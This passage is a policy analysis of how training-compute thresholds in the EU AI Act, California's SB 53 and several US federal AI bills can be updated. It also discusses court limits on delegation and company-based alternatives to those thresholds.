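A developer in that position can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how:

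1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan their compute in advance, this can mean notifying before training starts.
2. With the notification, it may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, for instance because its actual or forecast test scores are well below the frontier. The burden of proof is on the developer, and it cannot rely on the safeguards it has added.
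3. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments.
4. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end. The developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

Rebuttal exempts models from an outdated threshold one at a time, and each case takes up officials' time. Designation can cover capable models that the threshold misses because they were trained with little compute, such as DeepSeek's. It could also cover models that gain their abilities from tools after training. The European Commission's preliminary view is that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

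### How quickly the threshold could change

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. This is a duty, but it has no deadline. The article gives two examples of developments that might call for a change: better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold, and more efficient hardware, which is a reason to raise it.

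The Commission may also add benchmarks and other indicators. It is less clear whether the Commission could stop counting FLOP altogether, much as American officials doubted that they could replace MTOPS without a change in the law.

Article 97 sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the delegated act and sends it to Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object. Either can extend that period by another three months. To block the act, Parliament needs a majority of all its members and the Council a qualified majority, but neither has to vote in favour for it to pass. The Commission normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. Leaving aside the time to prepare the draft, a change would take

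4 weeks + 3 months ≈ 4 months,

or about seven months with the extension.

The procedure could lawfully take only a few weeks, because the act can take effect as soon as both institutions have said that they will not object. Even the ordinary four months is shorter than the 317 days that the US Commerce Department needed just to propose its reporting rule. But at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would slightly more than double in those four months, before the new threshold applied.

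### The requests to raise it

France was the first to ask the Commission to update the threshold. In a document dated 20 January 2025, it urged the Commission to do so by 2 August, when the duties for model developers would start to apply, according to Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. France had a company to protect, the model developer Mistral. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) cites Epoch AI's finding that Mistral's Large 2 was already over the threshold.

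Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that by July Germany was also pressing for a higher threshold, and that both governments wanted to lighten the burden on local firms. An industry submission, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, requested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ideally before August.

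Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed case for 10^26 in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre. They thought the threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In their view, a threshold of 10^25 would also catch older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and give the regulator more models than it could properly evaluate. They recommended reviewing the threshold twice a year and setting it high enough each time to allow for the growth in training compute expected before the next review, which they estimated at about twofold in six months.

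Erben and colleagues accepted that more efficient training was a reason to lower the threshold, but only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many old models. They assumed that training runs were growing faster than efficiency was improving, though they stressed how uncertain the measurements were. If Epoch AI's later best guess is right, efficiency is improving faster than training runs are growing. A threshold of 10^26 might also have failed to cover GPT-5.

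The Commission's response has been slow:

- **July 2025:** It planned to brief member states in September on updating the threshold, and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify digital law.
- **February 2026:** An internal note put a review of the threshold among the year's priorities for the Act, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which might have reduced the Act's dependence on compute.
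- **April 2026:** It still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold, reported Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

There is no sign of a decision since. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the AI Board, where member states advise the Commission, met in September to discuss enforcement priorities, recent incidents and market surveillance. The summary of its November meeting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) does not mention the threshold either. The Commission also does not appear to have designated any model below 10^25 FLOP or exempted any model above it. This is less certain, because the Commission protects companies' business secrets when it considers their arguments, so an exemption could go unreported.

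### Changing coverage through guidelines

The Commission has been quicker where it did not need a delegated act. It published its guidelines on 18 July 2025, 87 days after opening a public consultation on them. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Act defines a general-purpose model without a numerical threshold, so the Commission set one. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. The Commission had proposed a lower threshold in the consultation, but raised it after deciding that some of its examples, small models that universities and non-profits had trained for research, were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

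The compute threshold is only a guide. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP. A model can also be covered as an exception. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP. ESM3 generates proteins rather than language or pictures, so the Commission would first have to accept that it is general-purpose.

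The guidelines also deal with companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For GPT-4, at Epoch AI's estimate, that would be

(2.1 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

The rule exempts the many businesses that make small adjustments to a model, but like other compute thresholds, it can miss large gains in capability that require little compute. Reasoning training increased the compute used for DeepSeek's R1-Zero by only about a fifth, yet it made the model far better at mathematics. An outside company that had done the same to DeepSeek's base model would have stayed below the one-third threshold.

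When the original developer upgrades a model, however, the Commission treats everything the developer has done since the start of the main pretraining run as work on a single model. Later training therefore counts towards the model's total compute, and the duty to assess risks continues after release. This answers part of Leicht's complaint that the Act does not suit products that developers release and improve in stages.

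### The Digital Omnibus

The EU has to pass an amending law to change anything outside the delegated powers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took 231 days from the Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to the final act on 8 July 2026. That is only a few weeks longer than a delegated act would take with the full objection period.

The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI. The rules for listed uses were due on 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws now apply from August 2028, a year later than planned.

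One of the lawmakers' two main reasons was that technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, were late. Neither reason was that AI had changed too fast. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, gives the dates for the standards. The Commission requested them from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and the rest are unfinished.

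The other reason was that national governments had been slow to set up their enforcement systems. Each was supposed to name a single contact point by August 2025, but only eight had told the Commission of theirs by March 2026, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

This supports the claim that detailed rules take longer to write than a generation of models lasts. But it concerns the rules for uses of AI, and those rules depend heavily on standards. The duties for frontier developers took effect on time in August 2025 without any standards. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models, and points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice instead.

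The Commission first proposed starting the high-risk rules once the standards were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Governments were wary of an open-ended start. Denmark welcomed the switch to fixed deadlines in comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected.

Lawmakers also used the Omnibus to amend the Act to ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, which had spread since 2024. So the EU can respond to a new use of AI through ordinary legislation in under eight months, at least when almost nobody will defend that use.

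### Reviews and staff

The new ban also shows what a fixed review can do. Under Article 112, the Commission must consider every year whether to change the list of banned uses, and the Omnibus cites that duty. The same yearly review covers the list of high-risk uses, but not the compute threshold. The 2024 text requires an evaluation of the whole Act only by August 2029 and every four years after that. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, they would grow 625-fold between one evaluation and the next:

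5^4 = 625.

Another evaluation, due by August 2028, will assess whether the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has enough powers and resources. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, test models and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The unit that uses these powers had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). GovAI's median forecast is 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, or about two for each staff member, though some of those models will never reach the European market.

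Because the office has so few staff, it depends heavily on what companies report about themselves. Uuk describes an open letter asking EU leaders for the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results. In November 2026 the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and where these had affected the EU. A higher threshold would leave the staff fewer models to monitor but would not help them verify what the largest developers tell them.

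### Predictability or reluctance

There is a reasonable case for leaving the threshold alone. Developers need to know which rules will apply before they commit to a training run, and a run takes two to six months. Experts disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold, so an early change might soon need reversing. The matter was also less urgent because the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026. Finally, the old threshold's errors are mostly cases where it covers a model it shouldn't, which the developer can correct by rebutting the presumption.

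But the Commission can make changes predictable by announcing them in advance, without putting off the decision. Erben and colleagues suggested that the regulator publish its expected range for future thresholds so that companies can plan. Between France's request and December 2026, the Commission had time to complete the four-month procedure five times. It could also have announced that it had reviewed the threshold and meant to keep it, which would have given developers more certainty than its silence did.

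The delay therefore looks more like reluctance by the Commission than a failure of the legal mechanism. OSHA could not revise its exposure limits without hundreds of findings, whereas the Commission needs only to judge that a change is necessary and avoid a veto. But the words "when necessary" let it postpone that judgment indefinitely. A fixed review date, or a duty to publish reasons for keeping the threshold, would make postponement harder without forcing the Commission to change it.

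## Who may change the threshold under American state laws and federal bills

The European Commission has the power to change its AI threshold but has not used it. American lawmakers have mostly been unwilling to grant similar power. California's law and several federal bills set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and small differences in the wording of their clauses on updating it matter a great deal.

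Suppose a developer trains a model on 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a few weeks after officials finish their latest review of the threshold, the model turns out to give amateurs real help with biological weapons. The model would already be over the EU threshold, but it has only a fifth of the compute needed to reach the threshold in the United States.

Such a model could appear soon. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, something that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 2 × 10^25 after

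ln 5 ÷ ln r years.

That is about eight months at Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold yearly fall, or two years and four months at the slow end of its range, a twofold yearly fall.

### California's change from regulations to recommendations

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have delegated the broadest power to change the threshold. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. From January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute figure by regulation and updated it every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency could have raised or lowered the figure. If it missed the date, the original figure would have stayed in force until it acted.

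However, the agency had no power over the $100 million, which changed only with inflation. Assume that a rented AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 1.4 × 10^18 an hour, and costs $2 to $3 an hour. Training the model in the example would take

(2 × 10^25) ÷ (1.4 × 10^18) ≈ 14 million chip-hours,

which comes to between $28 million and $42 million. The agency could have cut the compute threshold to 10^25 and the model would still have been outside the law. Where a definition joins two conditions with "and", a power to lower one of them achieves little if the other is fixed.

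In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The power to update the threshold would not have resolved this problem, because the cost condition would still have excluded cheaper models.

The governor then asked a group of experts for advice. In a report published in June 2025, they urged flexible thresholds "to avoid ossification". They thought compute was the most attractive measure based on development cost, but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes. They also wanted lawmakers to provide a way to replace the measure as well as update the number.

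SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, follows this advice only in part. An earlier version would have let the Attorney General adopt regulations to update the definition of a large developer. The final law instead requires the state's Department of Technology to make recommendations to the legislature about whether and how to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, and later reports are due annually.

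The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. These criteria favour compute over capability tests, although tests would better identify the model in the example. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes, so if Congress chose a poor threshold, California might copy it.

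The yearly deadline is still an improvement on the EU's duty to act "when necessary", because California's officials cannot postpone the question indefinitely, and if the legislature ignores their advice, it does so publicly. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect how California carries out SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included another way to reach smaller models, which was to cover any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A developer that had made the dangerous model this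 way would have been covered without any change to the threshold.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. New York put an office in its Department of Financial Services in charge of oversight. A general power to write rules does not normally let such an office change a number in the statute. The legislature has to expressly grant the power to change it, as California's legislature did in SB 1047.

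### Bills that leave the decision to Congress

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024) would have required officials to send Congress recommendations every two years. Its sponsors introduced it on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat), would give officials a larger role (U.S. Senate, 2025). The Secretary of Energy "may, by a rule, propose a new definition" of an advanced AI system, which could have a higher or lower compute threshold or not use compute at all. But the new definition would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it and the president signed the resolution or Congress overrode a veto.

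A joint resolution of this kind goes through the same stages as an ordinary law. The bill sets no deadline for a vote and no fast-track procedure in the Senate, where opponents could block the resolution unless 60 senators voted to end debate. The Secretary's rule would put a specific proposal before Congress, but Congress could already amend the definition without such a rule.

Under the export law for fast computers, by contrast, the president's new level took effect after a waiting period unless Congress passed a law to stop it. Congress could block a change in either system, but when it did nothing, the export limit rose, whereas the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold would stay the same.

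The two senators had reason to be cautious, because their definition determines who faces severe penalties. A covered developer would have to join a federal testing programme and hand over its code, training data or model weights on request. If it refused, it could not deploy its system and would be fined at least $1 million a day.

The Secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The plan would have to propose ways for regulation to adapt as algorithms improve. Congress would therefore receive regular reports on the gap between the threshold and the technology, much as California's legislature will.

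### A power that only works upwards

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let an agency change the threshold without going back to Congress. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who led the bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees that day (LegiScan, 2026).

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) explains that the 10^26 figure counts the original training run and any substantial modification afterwards. Reasoning training would therefore count. Section 3(f) has four parts:

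1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may by regulation increase" the compute threshold. The same power covers the bill's revenue and spending thresholds for larger developers.
2. The Under Secretary must choose the level best calculated to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. The factors to consider include advances in algorithms and hardware.
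3. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds, decide "whether an increase is warranted", and publish the decision and its basis.
4. A change takes effect at least 180 days after publication of the final rule.

The word "increase" prevents the Under Secretary from reaching the model in the example. Any new threshold T must be at least 10^26, so

2 × 10^25 < 10^26 ≤ T.

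No permitted value of T puts the model above the threshold, however dangerous it is and however good the evidence.

This conflicts with the criteria in the same section, because better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. An Under Secretary who took proper account of them could decline to raise the threshold but could not lower it. The two-year review has the same gap, since it is limited to whether the threshold is too low.

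The six-month waiting period also looks better suited to a power to raise or lower the threshold. A company newly covered by a lower threshold would need that time to prepare. Raising the threshold only removes duties, so the wait mostly keeps companies under rules that the agency has already decided they do not need.

The bill also defines catastrophic risk to cover only risks from a "frontier model", which must exceed the compute threshold, so the model in the example cannot present a catastrophic risk under the bill. Even if Congress changed "increase" to "increase or decrease", a developer could still argue that the criteria gave the agency no ground for lowering the threshold. Congress would also need to define catastrophic risk without referring to the threshold.

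An agency that can only raise the threshold can still address overcounting. GovAI's median forecast is that the number of models above 10^26 will more than triple in the two years after 2026, and many of the older ones may need little attention. Raising the threshold would let the agency concentrate on newer models. The increase-only limit also means small developers can be sure that officials cannot bring them under the law by lowering the threshold.

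But the bill sets no upper limit on the threshold. If the Under Secretary raised it to 10^27 FLOP to follow the expected growth in training runs, the change would exempt every model in Epoch AI's published estimates, the largest of which is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Opponents could cite the criteria to challenge the decision in court, but the models would be exempt in the meantime unless a judge suspended the rule.

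The duties would be easier to update than the threshold. The Under Secretary would have to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The agency could keep improving the requirements for covered developers, but it could not extend them to a dangerous model that the threshold excluded.

### The bills of late 2026

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and there are now two other proposals. According to Hashim and colleagues, the proposals share a structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department sets up evaluations and the government can block dangerous models. The definition of a covered model matters much more when the government can block models than it does in a transparency law.

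The MONITOR Act depends most heavily on its definition of an advanced model, because developers would need approval before releasing one. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Developers would have a strong incentive to keep models just below the threshold, where they would need no permission, and the regulator would need a quick way to respond when they did.

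The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic sponsor, said in a press release that it was "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Her co-sponsor Don Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text. Whether the law can adapt will depend on who may change the definition of a frontier model, in which direction and with whose consent.

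Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, they would apply from July 2028. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow by a factor of

2^(18 ÷ 3.6) = 2^5 = 32

in the meantime. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the draft's biggest problem.

A regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and 18 months would be fast for an American agency. OSHA took more than five times as long on average. The draft also deals with part of the delay by letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Jacobs describes this as a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It would help in the example only if Congress let the Secretary use it on models below the final law's threshold.

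None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a very different position, in which the federal government actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Under the bills, if Congress failed to correct a bad threshold, a state still could. For example, if Congress kept 10^26, California could lower its own threshold to 10^25, and a developer doing business there would have to comply.

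### The dangerous model under each clause

The table shows who could bring models of 2 × 10^25 FLOP under each measure as a class, and how soon.

| Measure | Who could do it | How soon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The state legislature; the agency could not remove the $100 million condition | When a new law took effect |
| SB 53 | The state legislature, with or without a recommendation | On signature, with two-thirds of each house; otherwise usually the next 1 January |
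| 2024 Senate bill | Congress | No deadline; up to two years until the next recommendations |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Secretary proposes; Congress and the president approve | No deadline |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Congress | No deadline |

No official could do it alone under any of these clauses, including the two that let an agency issue a binding new threshold.

California could act fastest if its politicians agreed, because the legislature does not have to wait for the Department of Technology's report and an urgency law takes effect as soon as the governor signs it. If lawmakers did wait for the department, the change could take two years. If the model proved dangerous in January 2027, just after the first report, the next report would be due by January 2028. An ordinary bill might then pass in September 2028 and apply from January 2029.

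A version of the FRONTIER Act that let the Under Secretary lower the threshold would avoid the wait for the next review, since the power to issue a regulation does not depend on one. But it would still be slow. If the agency wrote the rule in 180 days, the time it has for its first rules on safety frameworks, the change would take

180 + 180 = 360 days.

That would be quick for notice-and-comment rulemaking. At the pace of Commerce's reporting rule, which took 317 days to reach a proposal, the new threshold could not apply for at least

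317 + 180 = 497 days,

even before allowing any time for comments and a final rule. The agency might be able to skip the comments in an emergency, but the bill has no exception to the final 180 days. Congress could shorten that period for models that pose an immediate danger.

In the EU, the Commission can deal with one dangerous model faster by designating it individually. Neither SB 53 nor the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has an equivalent, and the July FRONTIER Act defines frontier models by compute alone. Designation would have suited the example well because officials would have needed evidence about only one model and would not have had to decide whether the law should cover every other model of that size.

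### What the Supreme Court lets Congress delegate

Congress may have written narrow clauses partly because the Supreme Court has become more suspicious of agency power. Three decisions affect how much more authority Congress could give agencies.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" for decisions of vast economic and political significance. The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a general provision of the Clean Air Act to push electricity generation away from coal. An AI regulator would face the same objection if it brought many more companies under the law using only a general power to write necessary rules. A clause that expressly let it lower the compute threshold would be a strong answer to that objection.

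Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but decide for themselves what it means. The Court accepted, however, that Congress can expressly give an agency the power to define a term. One of its examples was a labour law with exemptions that the Labor Secretary has "defined and delimited" by regulation. In such cases, judges check that the agency has stayed within its power and given good reasons.

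Careless wording is therefore riskier than it used to be. The July FRONTIER Act numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, but the updating clause refers to them by letter. The letters follow the order of the definitions ("l" means definition 12), so a judge would probably see what the drafters meant. Congress can easily fix the mismatch before passing the bill, and has no good reason to leave it for a company's lawyers to argue over.

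The third decision, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), supports delegation most strongly. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" when it lets an agency make policy. The challengers argued that a law letting the Federal Communications Commission set the contributions that telephone companies pay towards universal service needed a numerical limit. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, finding that the law's purposes and conditions limited the agency enough.

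Congress could therefore let an agency move an AI threshold without setting a maximum and minimum. Setting them would still make the delegation less likely to be struck down, since three justices dissented and a later Court might be stricter.

A clause drafted with these cases in mind would do four things:

- name the definition that the agency may change;
- authorise it to raise, lower or replace the measure;
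- state which models the definition should cover, without using the old threshold to describe them;
- list the evidence that the agency must consider.

The FRONTIER Act already does much of this for increases. Its explicit delegation for increases suggests that the omission of decreases was deliberate.

The three decisions concern federal agencies and do not limit what a state legislature may delegate under the state's constitution. California courts have long allowed delegation if the legislature decides the basic policy and provides adequate safeguards. The legislature could therefore have kept the Attorney General's power in SB 53.

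Another Supreme Court case, *INS v. Chadha* (1983), prevents Congress from copying the EU's procedure exactly. In the EU, either Parliament or the Council can stop a delegated act alone. In *Chadha*, the Court struck down a provision that let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision by itself. Congress can therefore block an agency's rule only by passing a law, which requires the president's signature or a veto override.

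### Legislative control or an agency's judgment

The best reason for leaving the decision to the legislature is that changing the threshold changes who has to obey the law. Under GovAI's forecast for the end of 2026, an official who lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would roughly triple the number of models covered. If the law requires licenses or imposes fines of $1 million a day, it is reasonable to want elected representatives to vote on such a change.

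Legislative control also makes it harder for an administration to weaken the law. An agency opposed to regulation could use its power under the FRONTIER Act to raise the threshold above almost every existing model, whereas under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill it would need Congress to agree. Commerce's treatment of Anthropic gives companies another reason for caution, because officials who can restrict a model by private letter might also be tempted to choose a threshold that covered one company and exempted its competitors.

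Congress, however, is an unreliable source of routine updates. It has not yet passed a law regulating frontier AI, and later amendments would compete for time with the rest of its agenda. Members who wanted to weaken the law could also use an amendment about the threshold to reopen its other provisions. The case for legislative control is stronger for the decision to regulate than for the technical updates that keep the threshold accurate.

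Congress would also keep some control after delegating. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, it can cancel a new rule by joint resolution, using a procedure that avoids the Senate's 60-vote requirement. It did this in 2001 to OSHA's rule on repetitive strain. Because the president can veto the resolution, the check works best after a change of administration. Still, an agency that expanded its reach recklessly could lose the rule and be barred from issuing one that was substantially the same.

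Congress could also let the agency set the threshold only within a range, such as 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, and require a new law for anything outside it. The agency could then cover models like the one in the example, but could not regulate university projects or exempt the whole industry. The range would go out of date, because by Epoch AI's best guess a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need less than 10^25 after a year. Congress would also need to let the agency designate individual models below the range.

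## Proposals to regulate companies, license verifiers or limit the speed of development

An official with the power to update a threshold still has to work out the right number, and do so again a year later. Some proposals would make that number matter less by regulating AI companies as a whole, letting licensed private bodies choose the tests, or slowing development until institutions can keep up.

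### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a law for frontier AI should apply to the large companies at the frontier, whatever models they build. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the paper, which Dean Ball co-wrote before he joined the White House science office.

The two accept that laws routinely use proxies, but think training compute is a bad one because the methods behind AI progress keep changing. Compute will also get harder to count. If models keep learning after release, a law would have to specify whether the compute customers use counts as training. If a covered model invents a more efficient design, the law would have to specify whether it also covers a small model built on that design. An agency could answer such questions, but it would have to keep doing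 so, and two states might answer them differently.

A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities. Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or many small models working together might do what a large one can.

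They compare AI companies with banks. American law regulates many financial firms by size and other characteristics, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. The law regulates drugs one product at a time, because a drug does not usually become riskier after it goes on sale.

Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier, and expect those firms and their budgets to change much more slowly than the models.

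Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties, from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, without endorsing any in particular. Measures such as requiring a chief risk officer who reports to the board fall in between. A company might have to report regularly on dangerous capabilities in anything it was training, storing or deploying, and disclose major decisions between reports. Officials would then not have to decide whether an upgrade counted as a new model.

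Identifying companies mainly by their spending is a good answer to the claim that definitions describe a temporary technical design, although the sample clause also mentions "deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures". It does not address slow rulemaking. If Congress left the duties to an agency, the companies would be easy to identify but would have no rules to follow until the agency wrote them.

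### Compute and money in the FRONTIER Act

The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act combines a test based on training compute with one based on company finances. It applies only to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer's obligations then depend on its revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of its affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
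| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

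A developer must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. Spending of $1 billion over three years is an average of about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure. The revised bill may set different amounts.

The tiers do not make the bill company-based in the way that Ball and Ramakrishnan intended. A large developer's safety framework has to cover only its *frontier models*, which the bill defines by compute. If a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars built a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it would not have to mention the model in its framework. The reporting duty that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed would cover that model because it applies to everything the company builds.

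### Three awkward developers

A lab that sells nothing might raise billions of dollars from investors, spend $3 billion a year, and train a model above 10^26 FLOP that it uses only for its own research. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would cover the lab as soon as it planned to spend the first billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, it might never leave the lowest tier. It would have to report serious incidents, and the Commerce Secretary could halt its work in an emergency, but it would not need a safety framework or an auditor. If it did not release the model, it would not have to publish a report on it either.

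The July bill does not define "gross revenues", which could matter a good deal here. If interest counts, $1 billion in the bank at 4% would bring in

$1 billion × 0.04 × 3 = $120 million

over three years, enough to pass the revenue test for a large developer. An earlier discussion draft would have made the gap wider, because it defined large developers by revenue of more than $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Congress could fix the problem by requiring either high revenue or high spending instead of both.

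Neither proposal would cover a small, efficient developer. A company that spends $100 million a year and trains a model with about as much compute as DeepSeek used would be at a tenth of Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold, and its model would be far below 10^26 FLOP. Such developers may become common. Epoch AI's best guess is that the cost of training a model to a given capability falls 15-fold a year. At that rate, matching the capability of a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $67 million next year. Total research budgets would fall more slowly, since they also cover staff and failed experiments.

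Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this point. They think that if dangerous capabilities spread widely, regulating the leading companies will still be necessary but may not be enough, and they say they have no very good answer for everyone else. A second set of company rules might work if only a few firms behind the frontier could build dangerous models. Because controls on who may possess or use a model would threaten personal liberty, Ball and Ramakrishnan put more weight on making critical infrastructure harder to attack. A spending trigger therefore solves the problem of outdated compute thresholds only for the biggest developers.

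The third developer splits itself into two companies, one for research and one for products. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier an evasive split would be obvious. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates to address such splits, but its definition needs repair because, read literally, it covers only companies that control one another "through an intermediary" and leaves out a parent that owns a subsidiary directly.

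A genuine separation is harder to deal with. If no one controls both halves, neither is an affiliate of the other. A new research company that spent $4 billion a year would pass the $1 billion test after three months, but would need

$10 billion ÷ $4 billion a year = 2.5 years

to pass the $10 billion one, unless officials attributed the old company's spending to it. It could also keep its revenue down by licensing its models cheaply to its former parent. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause handles this case better, because it includes planned spending and ignores revenue.

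### Letting licensed verifiers choose the tests

The FRONTIER Act's top tier is also meant to keep the tests up to date. A very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess whether developers manage their risks adequately.

The idea resembles the "regulatory markets" that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed. Their system would work in four steps:

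1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk.
2. Private regulators work out how to achieve it and apply for licences.
3. Every AI company has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government checks whether the regulators are achieving the outcome, and can withdraw their licences if they are not.

An acceptable level of risk should stay relevant longer than a list of tests, and competition should reward regulators who find better or cheaper methods. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, makes a similar case. A private body can hire specialists at salaries an agency could not pay, and it can replace a test without notice-and-comment rulemaking.

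The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would mainly assess companies and recommend changes, so they would have less power than Hadfield and Clark's regulators. The U.S. House of Representatives text does set an outcome-based standard, requiring a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Changes in AI design will not make that standard obsolete, but two competent verifiers could disagree about whether the same model meets it.

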